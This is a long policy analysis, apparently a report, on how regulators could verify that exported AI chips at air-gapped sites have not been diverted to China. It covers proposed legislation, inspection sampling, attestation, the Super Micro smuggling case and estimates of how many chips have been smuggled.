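Supporters have tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Huizenga drafted a similar addition in 2025, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*. The House passed its version of the 2027 bill on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Beijing protested against that month's push to add the Act and two other chip measures, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

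The scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy then gave the measures new momentum. In November House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed to join the package, which congressional leaders could release within days.

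Lawmakers were still considering the three bills on 8 December, according to Al Bayan's *فضيحة إنفيديا تشعل الكونغرس.. 3 قوانين أمريكية لتشديد الخناق على الصين* (2026). The report added that President Trump might oppose them, although Vice President Vance had just backed stricter measures. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists several documents for the defence bill but no compromise text.

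It is therefore too early to know whether the final text keeps the clauses that matter to offline sites. Faisal described the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that negotiators kept the alternatives to pings. A news summary can't show whether they also kept the clause on varying mechanisms, the exclusion for chips in the United States or the wording on who may attest. Changing "or" to "and" in the list of mechanisms would be enough to make pings compulsory, and every air-gapped site abroad would then fail to comply.

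If Congress kept the June timetable and the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, Commerce's recommendations would be due in late July 2027, its proposed regulations in late September and its final rule by the end of the year. Allied governments and companies with offline sites would have the best chance to influence the outcome in those months, because the amendment requires Commerce to consult the public before it decides which mechanism applies to whom.

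Later rules could be stricter. The June text gives Commerce two years to study improved mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so a site that satisfied the first rule in 2027 might face a new one as late as the end of 2030. A ministry planning a supercomputer that will run for six years can't assume that the first rule will stay unchanged for all six.

### The Validated End User programme

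BIS already has a way to approve data centres that doesn't depend on pings. In autumn 2024 it extended its Validated End User programme to data centres abroad. An operator applies once, and if BIS approves the site, suppliers can ship controlled chips there without a separate licence for each sale. In return the operator keeps an inventory, sends BIS reports twice a year and accepts on-site reviews by American officials.

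None of these conditions requires a live connection to the chips. Staff at an offline site can read serial numbers from the hardware, compile a list and send it out after a security review. The programme has no separate procedure for air-gapped operators, but its basic method would work for them.

If someone removed chips the day after the operator filed a report, the loss might not appear in a report for six months. A dishonest operator could also lie in the reports, which is why the on-site reviews matter.

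An allied defence ministry would have trouble with those reviews. A commercial data centre can escort an American official past its racks, but Asgard's rules seem designed to keep foreigners out. The ministry could try to negotiate a limited visit, or it could skip the programme and buy under an ordinary licence where it needs one. The programme is voluntary, so BIS can't use it to learn about sites that never apply.

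A small private plant may not bother to seek advance approval either, since approval is most valuable to operators that expect many shipments. A factory that buys three racks every few years could probably tolerate applying for a licence each time. The most likely offline applicant is a large commercial operator with an isolated section for banks or government agencies. It would already have staff who handle audits, and it could show inspectors the machines without revealing what the machines were running.

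If the Act passes, a site that has agreed to inventories and reviews might reasonably argue that it already meets the new requirement. The June text leaves that decision to Commerce. Recognising the programme would spare both sides a second inventory.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds, which are cloud companies that rent out GPUs, to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. The requirement doesn't depend on Congress, so it could affect some operators before the Act does.

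Nvidia introduced the software in late 2025 as an optional service. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings about the GPUs to a website that Nvidia hosts. This suits a neocloud, whose own customers already reach its machines over the internet. On an air-gapped server, the program could not reach the website to send its readings.

Faisal's account mentions neither an exception for offline customers nor a version of the software that works without a connection. Most offline sites need neither yet, because the requirement covers neoclouds, which rent out chips. A defence ministry or factory that owns its chips isn't renting them to anyone, and American classified clouds are outside the countries the requirement covers.

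The difficult case is a neocloud that runs an isolated cluster for a single sensitive customer. Suppose a European company rents out 20,000 connected GPUs and keeps another 2,000 offline for its country's defence ministry. If Nvidia applies the requirement to every chip the company owns, the company has to connect the military cluster, persuade Nvidia to exempt that cluster or buy its next GPUs elsewhere. It could also sell the 2,000 chips to the ministry, which the requirement wouldn't cover. A company with something to hide could make the same kind of sale, so Nvidia would want to check that the buyer was real.

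Nvidia could build an offline version. It already offers a licence server that runs inside a closed site and Trust Outpost for attestation. A similar product could collect signed readings from the GPUs and let staff take a summary out of the site every month. This would give Nvidia an inventory, but no timed reply it could use to locate the chips. Nvidia would also have to decide how late a summary could be before it treated the site as a problem, since security officers might hold one back for weeks.

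A private company can make such exceptions faster than Congress can amend a law, and it can do so without announcing them. Nvidia also earns money from the customers it would be excusing, so a regulator that relied on Fleet Intelligence would need to know which clusters Nvidia had left out and why.

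## How could an offline site prove that its chips are still there?

The most convincing way is to let inspectors in to pick chips at random, watch staff switch them on and verify each chip's identity. This is also the most intrusive method, and a defence ministry may refuse it. Methods that don't admit outsiders, such as sending out a signed list, can show that the operator still has access to its chips, but not where the chips are.

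Substitute verification is any check that a regulator accepts in place of network pings at an offline site, such as the on-site audits in recent drafts of the Chip Security Act. Of the methods that CSET assessed, only inspections and pings were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, so by that standard inspection is the only option for an offline site. The other methods are weaker, but a site could use them between inspections.

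### What inspectors do

A site normally sends its paperwork before the inspectors visit. Avellar and Grunewald list the export licence, the chips' serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. During the visit, the inspectors count the hardware, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the site's records, and take photographs stamped with the time and place.

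The list has to be accurate, because an inspector can't tell that a chip is missing unless it is on the list. BIS's licence and export records show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, but not how many it has today. Even with an inaccurate list, an inspector can spot a building too small to hold the chips its owner bought.

A classified site would object to much of this, because a map of the racks reveals its computing power and Avellar and Grunewald want the documents and photographs to go into an online BIS system. The site could instead keep the documents in the building, cover its screens and let the inspectors leave with only a signed result. The inspectors would still see roughly how large the machine is, so the site could hide its capacity from the public but not from them.

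### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If a share *p* of the chips is missing and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance that they discover at least one missing chip is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This formula appears in MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study of how inspectors could monitor data centres under a future AI treaty. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.)

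Suppose 10% of the chips are missing. Each check has a 90% chance of landing on a chip that is present, and the chance of this happening 29 times in a row is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. So 29 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Detecting a smaller shortfall takes more checks. The last two columns apply the percentages to a site with 10,000 chips at $50,000 each.

| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Chips missing | Value |
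|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,000 | $50 million |
| 1% | 299 | 100 | $5 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 | $500,000 |

The number of chips inspectors need to check barely depends on the size of the site, unless the site is small. Twenty-nine checks are about as likely to reveal a 10% shortfall among 3,000 chips as among 30,000. At very small sites, inspectors have to check a larger share of the chips. If two of a site's 216 chips are missing, inspectors need to check 168 to have a 95% chance of noticing.

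At five minutes per check, 29 checks take about two and a half hours, and 299 take 25 hours, or three to four working days for one inspector. The checks also have to be spread across servers. Thieves and smugglers usually take whole servers, so an inspector learns little more from checking all eight chips in one server than from checking one. The inspector should choose the serial numbers after arriving, so that staff can't prepare only the chips the inspector will ask to see.

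### The Super Micro case

The formula assumes that a check always exposes a missing chip. If prosecutors are right about a recent smuggling case, it may not.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user, and that the group then had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China.

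To satisfy Super Micro's own compliance staff, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. They then reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors released surveillance images that they say show Sun and a broker preparing the replicas. The two allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them elsewhere. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

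AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but the claims about Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

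Replicas make each check less likely to expose missing chips. Suppose a site has replaced 10% of its chips with replicas and an inspector recognises a replica one time in five. Each check then has only a 2% chance of exposing the fraud, and 29 checks detect it 44% of the time instead of 95%. The inspector would need 149 checks to reach 95% again. If the replicas fool the inspector every time, no number of checks will help.

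The servers were supposedly in storage, so nobody could expect to see them running. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, adds that the group helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space. Inspectors of stored chips should therefore open boxes at random and test the contents on a working machine.

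### Checking the chip instead of the sticker

Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with attestation from a chip that is switched on. A serial number sticker is easy to move, but the secret key inside a chip is much harder to copy.

The check needs no outside connection. The inspector brings a set of unpredictable numbers and a copy of the manufacturer's records for verifying signatures. Staff switch on the chosen server and unplug its network cables so that it can't pass a number to a real chip elsewhere for signing. The chip signs one of the numbers, and the inspector checks the signature against the records.

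The site's security officer won't want the inspector's laptop to leave after it has connected to a classified machine. The simplest solution is for the inspector to read the result off the screen and leave the laptop for staff to destroy. A $1,000 laptop costs little compared with the visit.

Attestation would also expose an owner who moved the same chips between two sites before each inspection and changed their serial number stickers. Serial numbers alone wouldn't reveal the move, but each chip's key stays the same, so the inspector would see that the second site's chips were the ones from the first.

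The remaining danger is a stolen key, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as the main security problem for remote location checks. To fool an inspector, a cheat would also have to hide a small computer with the stolen key inside each replica. The inspector could expose the replicas by setting a large calculation with a known answer. An H100-class chip can do 10¹⁷ operations in about five minutes, while an ordinary processor doing a trillion a second would need more than a day. Hardware fingerprints like those Tee and Happel have tested could provide another check, if they prove reliable outside small trials.

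### Who would inspect, and at what cost?

BIS has few people for this work. According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, it has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and conducts about 1,500 checks on foreign buyers a year, for every kind of controlled product. Grunewald proposes that importers hire private auditors accredited by BIS. If larger sites got more visits, about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted.

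Grunewald puts the cost at $2.5 million a year per million chips, or $2.50 per chip. That is about $3,000 for each of the 840 yearly inspections, which seems low for a visit to a secure site in another country. At $20,000 per inspection, the figure assumed earlier for a private plant, the total would be about $17 per chip per year. If allied governments have 43,000 offline chips, the largest earlier estimate, the same number of inspections per chip would mean about three inspections a month. So money shouldn't prevent inspections of offline sites, but finding inspectors whom both governments trust is likely to be much harder.

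Who chooses the auditor also matters, because an auditor that the importer hires and pays has a reason to be lenient. Prosecutors allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with the buyer's executives to control what auditors could see. Under Grunewald's proposal, BIS would approve each auditor's plan and penalise any firm that failed to carry it out, which would reduce the problem. BIS could reduce it further by assigning auditors to sites itself.

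Anyone who inspects a classified site needs a security clearance. An allied government could offer one of its own auditors from outside the defence ministry, perhaps with an American official watching from a less secret part of the building. This proves less than an independent inspection would, because the auditor and the ministry serve the same government. But the arrangement is reasonable if the government is a close ally and has no obvious motive to sell its chips to China.

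### A landmark server inside the perimeter

Inspectors can't stay all year, but a landmark server inside the air gap could ping each chip every day and log the results. Inspectors could read the log at their next visit, or staff could take a short summary of it off-site after a security review.

As with an ordinary ping, a fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but not where the landmark is. If the operator moved the landmark and all the chips to another country and reassembled them there, the replies would be as fast as before.

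Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a related idea, in which neighbouring systems regularly check that the others are still there. Anyone who wanted to move one unnoticed would have to move the whole "neighborhood". The checks show that the systems are together, but not where they are.

Inspectors therefore have to secure the landmark itself. Satellite positioning is too unreliable for this, so they could bolt the landmark to the building, put tamper-evident seals on it and add a motion sensor with its own battery. At each visit, they would check the seals and the sensor's record. One secure landmark can monitor thousands of chips, which makes the inspectors' work easier.

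The landmark's clock needs the same protection. If an operator slowed it to a tenth of its normal speed, a ten-millisecond reply would look like a one-millisecond reply, and a chip 1,000 km away would seem to be within 100 km. An operator who stole the landmark's signing key could write a false log without contacting any chips.

The hardware should be cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of about $25,000 a year for a landmark server, which would be $9 per chip at a site with 2,700 GPUs. The bigger obstacle is that a foreign government would be asking to put a device on a classified network, give it access to every server, and see what it had recorded. The host country could build the landmark itself, to a design that both sides had examined. It could also limit the summary to the percentage of chips that responded,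 to keep the total secret.

### Signed inventories over a one-way link

A site with an outbound one-way link could report on its chips without letting in a device or a visitor. Each chip would sign a dated statement, and a server would bundle the statements and send them out. At about 200 bytes per statement, the bundle for 10,000 chips would be two megabytes.

Such a report can't include a timed round trip, because an outbound-only link can't carry the verifier's challenge to the chip. The verifier knows when a statement left the site, but has to rely on the site or the chip's own clock for when the chip signed it.

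The chips might also have signed the statements long before the dates on them. A dishonest operator could have every chip sign a year's worth of dated statements in one afternoon, sell the chips and send out one bundle a month. To prevent this, the chips could sign something that nobody could have known in advance, such as that day's closing share prices, which staff would have to carry in. The verifier would then know that the chip had signed after the markets closed, but the chip could still have been anywhere on Earth.

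A signed inventory therefore shows that each chip still works and that the operator can get its signature, but it doesn't prove that the chips are still at the site. If the operator sold the chips to a buyer in China, the buyer could collect the signatures and send them back over the internet, and the operator could add them to the outgoing bundle. But the two would have to cooperate every month for years, and their messages could give investigators evidence. A thief wouldn't send signatures back, so the inventory would reveal the theft.

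Tavenner reports that CSET found inventory tools not secure enough to qualify on their own. The tools also raise security concerns for the site. A complete list of chips discloses the site's computing power, and a digital signature looks like random data, so a reviewer can't easily tell whether someone has hidden a secret in it. A site that requires a person to approve everything that leaves might reject the signed list for that reason alone.

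### Challenges carried in by hand

A site with no link can do something similar on paper or disk. The verifier sends an unpredictable number for each of, say, 29 randomly chosen chips. Staff carry the numbers in, the chips sign them, and staff carry the signatures out after a security review. The site can't pass off old signed statements as new, because a chip can't sign a number before the verifier has created it.

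The signature still doesn't show where the chip is, and a tighter deadline wouldn't help, because any deadline that a person carrying a disk can meet leaves a dishonest operator plenty of time to send the number to a chip in Shenzhen and get the signature back.

If a trusted person brought in the numbers and watched the chip sign them, that would be good evidence of the chip's location, but it would also amount to an inspection. Hand-carried challenges are most useful between inspections. They take little more than staff time, and if a chip fails to sign, the regulator knows which one to ask about next.

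### Sending selected chips out

Another approach is for owners to send chips to inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a register of chips and their owners and pick serial numbers at random. The owner of each selected chip would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. They would have to use an established courier, which makes it harder to ship the chip secretly from another country. Officials would check the chip and return it, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime.

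The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. A smuggler could physically beat it, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. But the smuggler would have to persuade the buyer to find one particular chip among thousands, remove it and get it across the border in time. Doing this repeatedly would be expensive and risky.

Officials must also guard against replicas and switched serial numbers. Attestation at the embassy would catch most of them. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, whereas CSET considers mail-in inspections less robust than pings. Part of the disagreement may be about how well embassy staff could tell a real chip from a fake. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the staff would need training and secure storage, and suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

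They argue that the extra work for owners would be small because data centres already replace some of their GPUs every year. This is true if BIS spreads its requests thinly over all exported chips, but less true if it wants strong evidence about one site. At the 0.45% rate cited earlier, a 2,700-GPU site replaces about 12 chips a year, so 29 returns would more than triple the number it had to swap. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks hold four GPUs per tray, and staff would probably have to pull out a whole tray to send one GPU.

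Classified sites would resist for a different reason. A working GPU, like a broken part, may still hold secret data, and a security officer may need more than 48 hours to decide whether it can leave. Even if the GPU could leave, the site might not want it back, because foreign officials would have had a chance to tamper with it.

The site would then lose a chip with each request. At $50,000 per chip, 29 requests a year would cost $1.45 million. A site that could afford this might invite an embassy official to a guardroom outside the secure area, prove the chip's identity there and then destroy it in front of the official. Most ministries would probably find it easier to admit a cleared inspector.

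For a private factory or bank, a return request could be more convenient than a visit, because no outsider has to enter the building. The company would still want to wipe the chip and confirm that it held no customer data or trade secrets.

### Video inspections and signed statements

Video can replace a visit in two ways. The site can install fixed cameras. Avellar and Grunewald recommend ones that sign their footage with a built-in key and stand within view of one another, so that if someone tampers with one, another films them. Laser scanners could add a second record of anything that moves. Alternatively, the auditor can direct a staff member with a camera, asking them to open a particular server or hold up a code.

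The main threat is fake video. Software can now generate a convincing scene in real time. The auditor makes unexpected requests to expose such fakes, but this defence weakens as the software gets better at following instructions, including the auditor's. Signed footage is more durable evidence, although it only proves which camera made the recording, so someone could still use a real camera to film a room full of replicas.

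Live video from a classified machine room would be hard to approve. It could show screens, documents, the faces of cleared staff and the size of the machine, and it needs a continuous outgoing connection. A less sensitive option is to film only the exits, on a separate network with no link to the computers. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and then leave cameras to check that none are taken out. This works well for a server, which takes two people or a trolley to move. But a single GPU could fit in a rucksack, so guards would also have to search bags.

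A signed statement from the operator reveals less than any other method. A ministry could certify once a year that it still has all its chips, without saying how many or letting anyone inspect the site. The statement's reliability depends entirely on who signs it. The buyer in the Super Micro case also allegedly provided false documents, and a shell company that expects to disappear has no reason to fear a penalty.

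An honest ministry's statement is more credible because many people would know if it were false. Removing 1,000 GPUs from a guarded building would involve technicians, guards and record-keepers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among ways to verify an AI treaty. They note that both methods need little new technology, but success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A ministry could strengthen its statement by giving cleared staff a protected way to report missing chips to another part of the government.

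### When an air gap helps inspectors

According to research on international AI agreements, an air gap can make verification easier. A treaty might limit what countries train or run on their AI chips, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. An operator could use hidden connections to run undeclared models or to link the site to others for a forbidden training run, and the inspectors' equipment could be used to steal the operator's secrets. Cutting or tightly limiting the site's outside connections reduces both risks.

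Scher and Thiergart describe a version that limits data flow. A group of 128 chips would have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. That link could carry a model's written answers, but not the huge volumes of data that chips exchange in training. They also discuss a data centre that both countries trust not to leak, where inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work. Baker and colleagues likewise call for small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

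MIRI's study asks whether an operator could get around such limits. It assumes that inspectors have placed taps, devices that copy and check traffic, on every optical cable out of a group of servers. The operator is a government that will cheat if it thinks it won't get caught. It could use a side channel, which is a way to send data through something not meant for communication, such as stray radio waves, sound or changes in power use. The study collects speeds that researchers have demonstrated:

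| Side channel | Demonstrated speed per second |
|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kilobits |
| Ultrasound through 6 m of air | 180 kilobits |
| Ultrasound through 63.5 mm of steel | 17 megabits |
| Changes in a processor's power use, with software alone | 1 kilobit |

Blocking all of these completely would be very expensive. MIRI argues that inspectors can instead tolerate a few kilobits per second, because that is too slow to be useful for large-scale cheating. At five kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, would take:

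70 billion bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 5,000 bits per second = 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years

The proposed defences are mostly simple. A sheet-metal enclosure and radio jammers would block or mask stray signals, and filters would remove signals from the power cables. Air gaps between racks would stop sound from passing through the metal. Cooling water can carry sound and electrical signals, so it would fall through open air into a tank to break the path. The study estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth about $32 million, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price.

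These figures come from three weeks of reading, and nobody has built the system. They leave out guards and inspections, which could cost much more than the metal and filters. Taking ten racks apart to look for hidden transmitters could destroy $40 million of hardware each time. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years, but only with a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware.

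The operator would also need a much stricter data-rate limit on the inspectors' devices than the inspectors need on the operator's chips. Five kilobits per second is too slow to copy a large model quickly, but it adds up to 54 megabytes a day, about as much text as a hundred novels, which would be a disastrous leak from an intelligence agency. One way to meet the stricter limit is for the inspectors' devices to store their findings inside the building and send out only a pass or fail.

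A site monitored this way could also easily prove that its chips were still there, because the guards, seals and cameras that stop data from escaping would make it hard to remove a server. But such monitoring is far too elaborate for an export rule that only requires knowing which country a chip is in.

### Comparing the methods

An allied defence ministry would probably do best with a yearly visit by a cleared inspector, including attestation of 29 to 299 chips, and a sealed landmark server to cover the months between visits. If the ministry won't accept the landmark, hand-carried challenges are a cheaper but weaker substitute. A private company could replace some of the visits with return requests. Signed inventories and statements are useful additions for any site, but a regulator that accepted them alone would be trusting the operator's word that the chips are still there.

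In the table, a dagger marks the author's own judgement. The other scores follow Avellar and Grunewald's ratings, with "invasive" entered as low secrecy and "relatively invasive" as medium.

| Method | Proof of location | Secrecy for the site | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection, serial numbers only | Medium† | Low | Medium† |
| Inspection with attestation | High | Low | Medium† |
| Landmark server inside the perimeter | High if the landmark is secure† | Medium† | Low† |
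| Signed inventory over a one-way link | Low† | Medium† | Low† |
| Challenge carried in by hand | Low† | Medium† | Low† |
| Random return of chips | High | Medium, but very low at classified sites† | Low for companies, high for classified sites† |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Medium, but low at classified sites† | Medium† |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Medium, but low at classified sites† | Low† |
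| Operator's signed statement | Low† | High† | Very low† |

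## How much does going offline help someone who is hiding chips?

A chip that is offline can't answer a ping, and going offline is far less of a burden for a smuggler than for a weapons laboratory. But investigators can still follow the sales records, electricity use and people involved. A missing reply is also a useful clue if most lawful offline owners have told the regulator not to expect replies from their chips, and if inspectors verify those claims.

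### Two ways to hide

A smuggler can falsely claim to run a lawful offline site, so that nobody expects the chips to respond to pings. For example, records might place the chips in a Malaysian engineering company's air-gapped data centre when they are actually in China. Alternatively, the smuggler can offer no explanation and run the diverted chips out of inspectors' reach, without ever responding to the verifier.

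Falsely claiming that chips are at a legitimate offline site makes their failure to report look normal, but the claim requires an address that an inspector can visit. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly needed warehouses full of replica servers to pass such inspections.

Someone hiding a cluster in China doesn't need a cover story, because American inspectors can't search the country for it. But every missing chip had a last known buyer, usually outside China. Regulators can question that company and stop others from selling it more chips, even if they never recover the missing ones.

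### How many chips have smugglers diverted, and who uses them?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power. It corresponds to 466,000 actual chips, because the unit counts a newer chip as more than one of Nvidia's H100s.

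The researchers reached this figure in two ways. First, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then increased the total to allow for undetected cases. They assumed that about a quarter of all diversion had been detected, with a range from 10% to 80%, and got a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Second, they estimated how many chips dealers inside China sell in a year, which gave a median of about 700,000. Selling banned chips isn't illegal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can count the dealers. The agreement between the two results is somewhat reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses about activity that nobody has observed.

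The reported cases alone come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for nearly 90% of that, but the evidence on Megaspeed is disputed, and the company denies smuggling. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found only about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but didn't say how many it found there. Nvidia also said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

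Without Megaspeed, the reported total would fall to about 171,000. Epoch AI's model already allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed had diverted nothing. In one of the new cases since the estimate, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

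Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, that would be at least 750,000 to 1 million chips. Smuggling during 2026 may explain part of the difference from Epoch AI's figure, but their estimate also relies on private data that outsiders can't check.

The users include AI developers, ordinary companies and universities. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing filings show Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belong to a drone distributor, whose supplier was a subsidiary of an online alcohol seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Epoch AI's cases include an order for a Chinese electrical appliance company. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced purchases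 by universities. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips also reached Russia, through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

Many Chinese companies have instead rented chips in other countries, which was generally legal until November 2026. Alibaba, for example, was a customer of Megaspeed. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out rented chips.

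### What a hidden operator gives up

A lawful air-gapped site has to cut every outside connection to keep attackers out, but someone hiding chips only has to keep replies from reaching the verifier. Their cluster can otherwise stay on the internet and avoid most of the burdens of an air gap.

| Burden | Lawful air-gapped site | Hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing in data, models and software | By hand or one-way link, after security checks | Mostly ordinary downloads |
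| Training AI agents on the live web | Impossible | Possible |
| Security-cleared staff | Required at classified sites | Not required |
| Remote help from the vendor | Very limited | Lost |
| Warranty repairs | Usually lost at classified sites | Lost |
| Renting chips to remote customers | Impossible | Possible, but leaves evidence |

The most serious burdens for a lawful offline developer are having no live web and no remote vendor support, but only the lack of vendor support affects a hidden cluster.

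Losing the warranty is a small cost. At the replacement rates discussed earlier, 0.45% to 1% a year, a hidden cluster of 2,000 chips would need nine to 20 new chips annually. At $50,000 each, they would cost $450,000 to $1 million, or at most 1% of the cluster's original $100 million cost. That is unlikely to deter buyers in China, who already accept much larger costs. In one alleged case on Epoch AI's list, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million.

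The effect of losing expert help is harder to estimate. It matters most for large training clusters and new chips, where even lawful operators have needed engineers from several companies to find a fault. An AI developer with strong engineers could probably cope without outside help. A university with 200 smuggled chips would have less expertise, but its problems would also be simpler.

Vendor involvement can expose a scheme, but not always. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI's count excludes diversions known to have failed but includes this order's 2,400 chips, so the visit apparently didn't keep them out of China.

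Some vendor staff may also be involved in smuggling. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the sale of 130 Nvidia B300 servers to Chinese customers, and described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes the case as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

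### Why an offline site abroad can't serve customers in China

A developer in Beijing needs a network connection to use a cluster in Malaysia, so a fully air-gapped site abroad is useless for the rental business that Megaspeed ran unless the customers travel to the building. Otherwise, the operator has to move the chips to China or keep the site connected. An operator that sells computing power to remote customers can't credibly say that an air gap stops its chips from answering a ping.

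The United States now restricts this business directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply AI chips to any data centre that the seller knows will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

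The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed in US export rules, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so it would take roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, and the rule also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive.

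A location ping can't enforce this rule. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass the location check in either case. Investigators would have to examine contracts, payments and network traffic to find out which it was doing.

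The rule could also increase smuggling. Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips may be willing to pay more for chips inside China, where they can use a cluster without any connection abroad.

### What a silent chip tells an investigator

Suppose a tracking regime covers one million exported chips. Smugglers have diverted 20,000 of them, and all of those are silent. Of the other 980,000, 5%, or 49,000, are at lawful offline sites. This is slightly more than the highest earlier estimate for allied governments, so it leaves a little room for companies. If all the other chips reply, the diverted share of the silent chips is:

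20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 49,000) ≈ 29%

If an investigator picked at random from all one million chips, only 2% of the picks would be diverted chips. Picking only from chips that don't report would improve those odds, but more than two in three leads would still point to an innocent owner, perhaps a defence ministry that resents being questioned.

Now suppose owners can register their chips as offline, and the owners of 95% of the lawful offline chips do so. Only 2,450 lawful chips are then silent without an explanation. If no smuggler registers, the share of diverted chips among the unregistered silent ones is:

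20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,450) ≈ 89%

Unreported broken and stored chips would lower this share. If 4,500 chips failed in a year and another 10,000 were in storage or transit, all unreported, the share would fall to 54%. The register would therefore work better if owners also had to report chips that were broken or not yet installed.

Smugglers can register too, which is the bigger problem. A front company that has lied on its export papers can easily lie on a registration form. The table shows what happens as smugglers register more of the 20,000 diverted chips. It again leaves out broken and stored chips.

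| Diverted chips falsely registered | Diverted share of unregistered silent chips | Diverted share of registered chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 18% |
| 18,000 | 45% | 28% |
| 20,000 | 0% | 30% |

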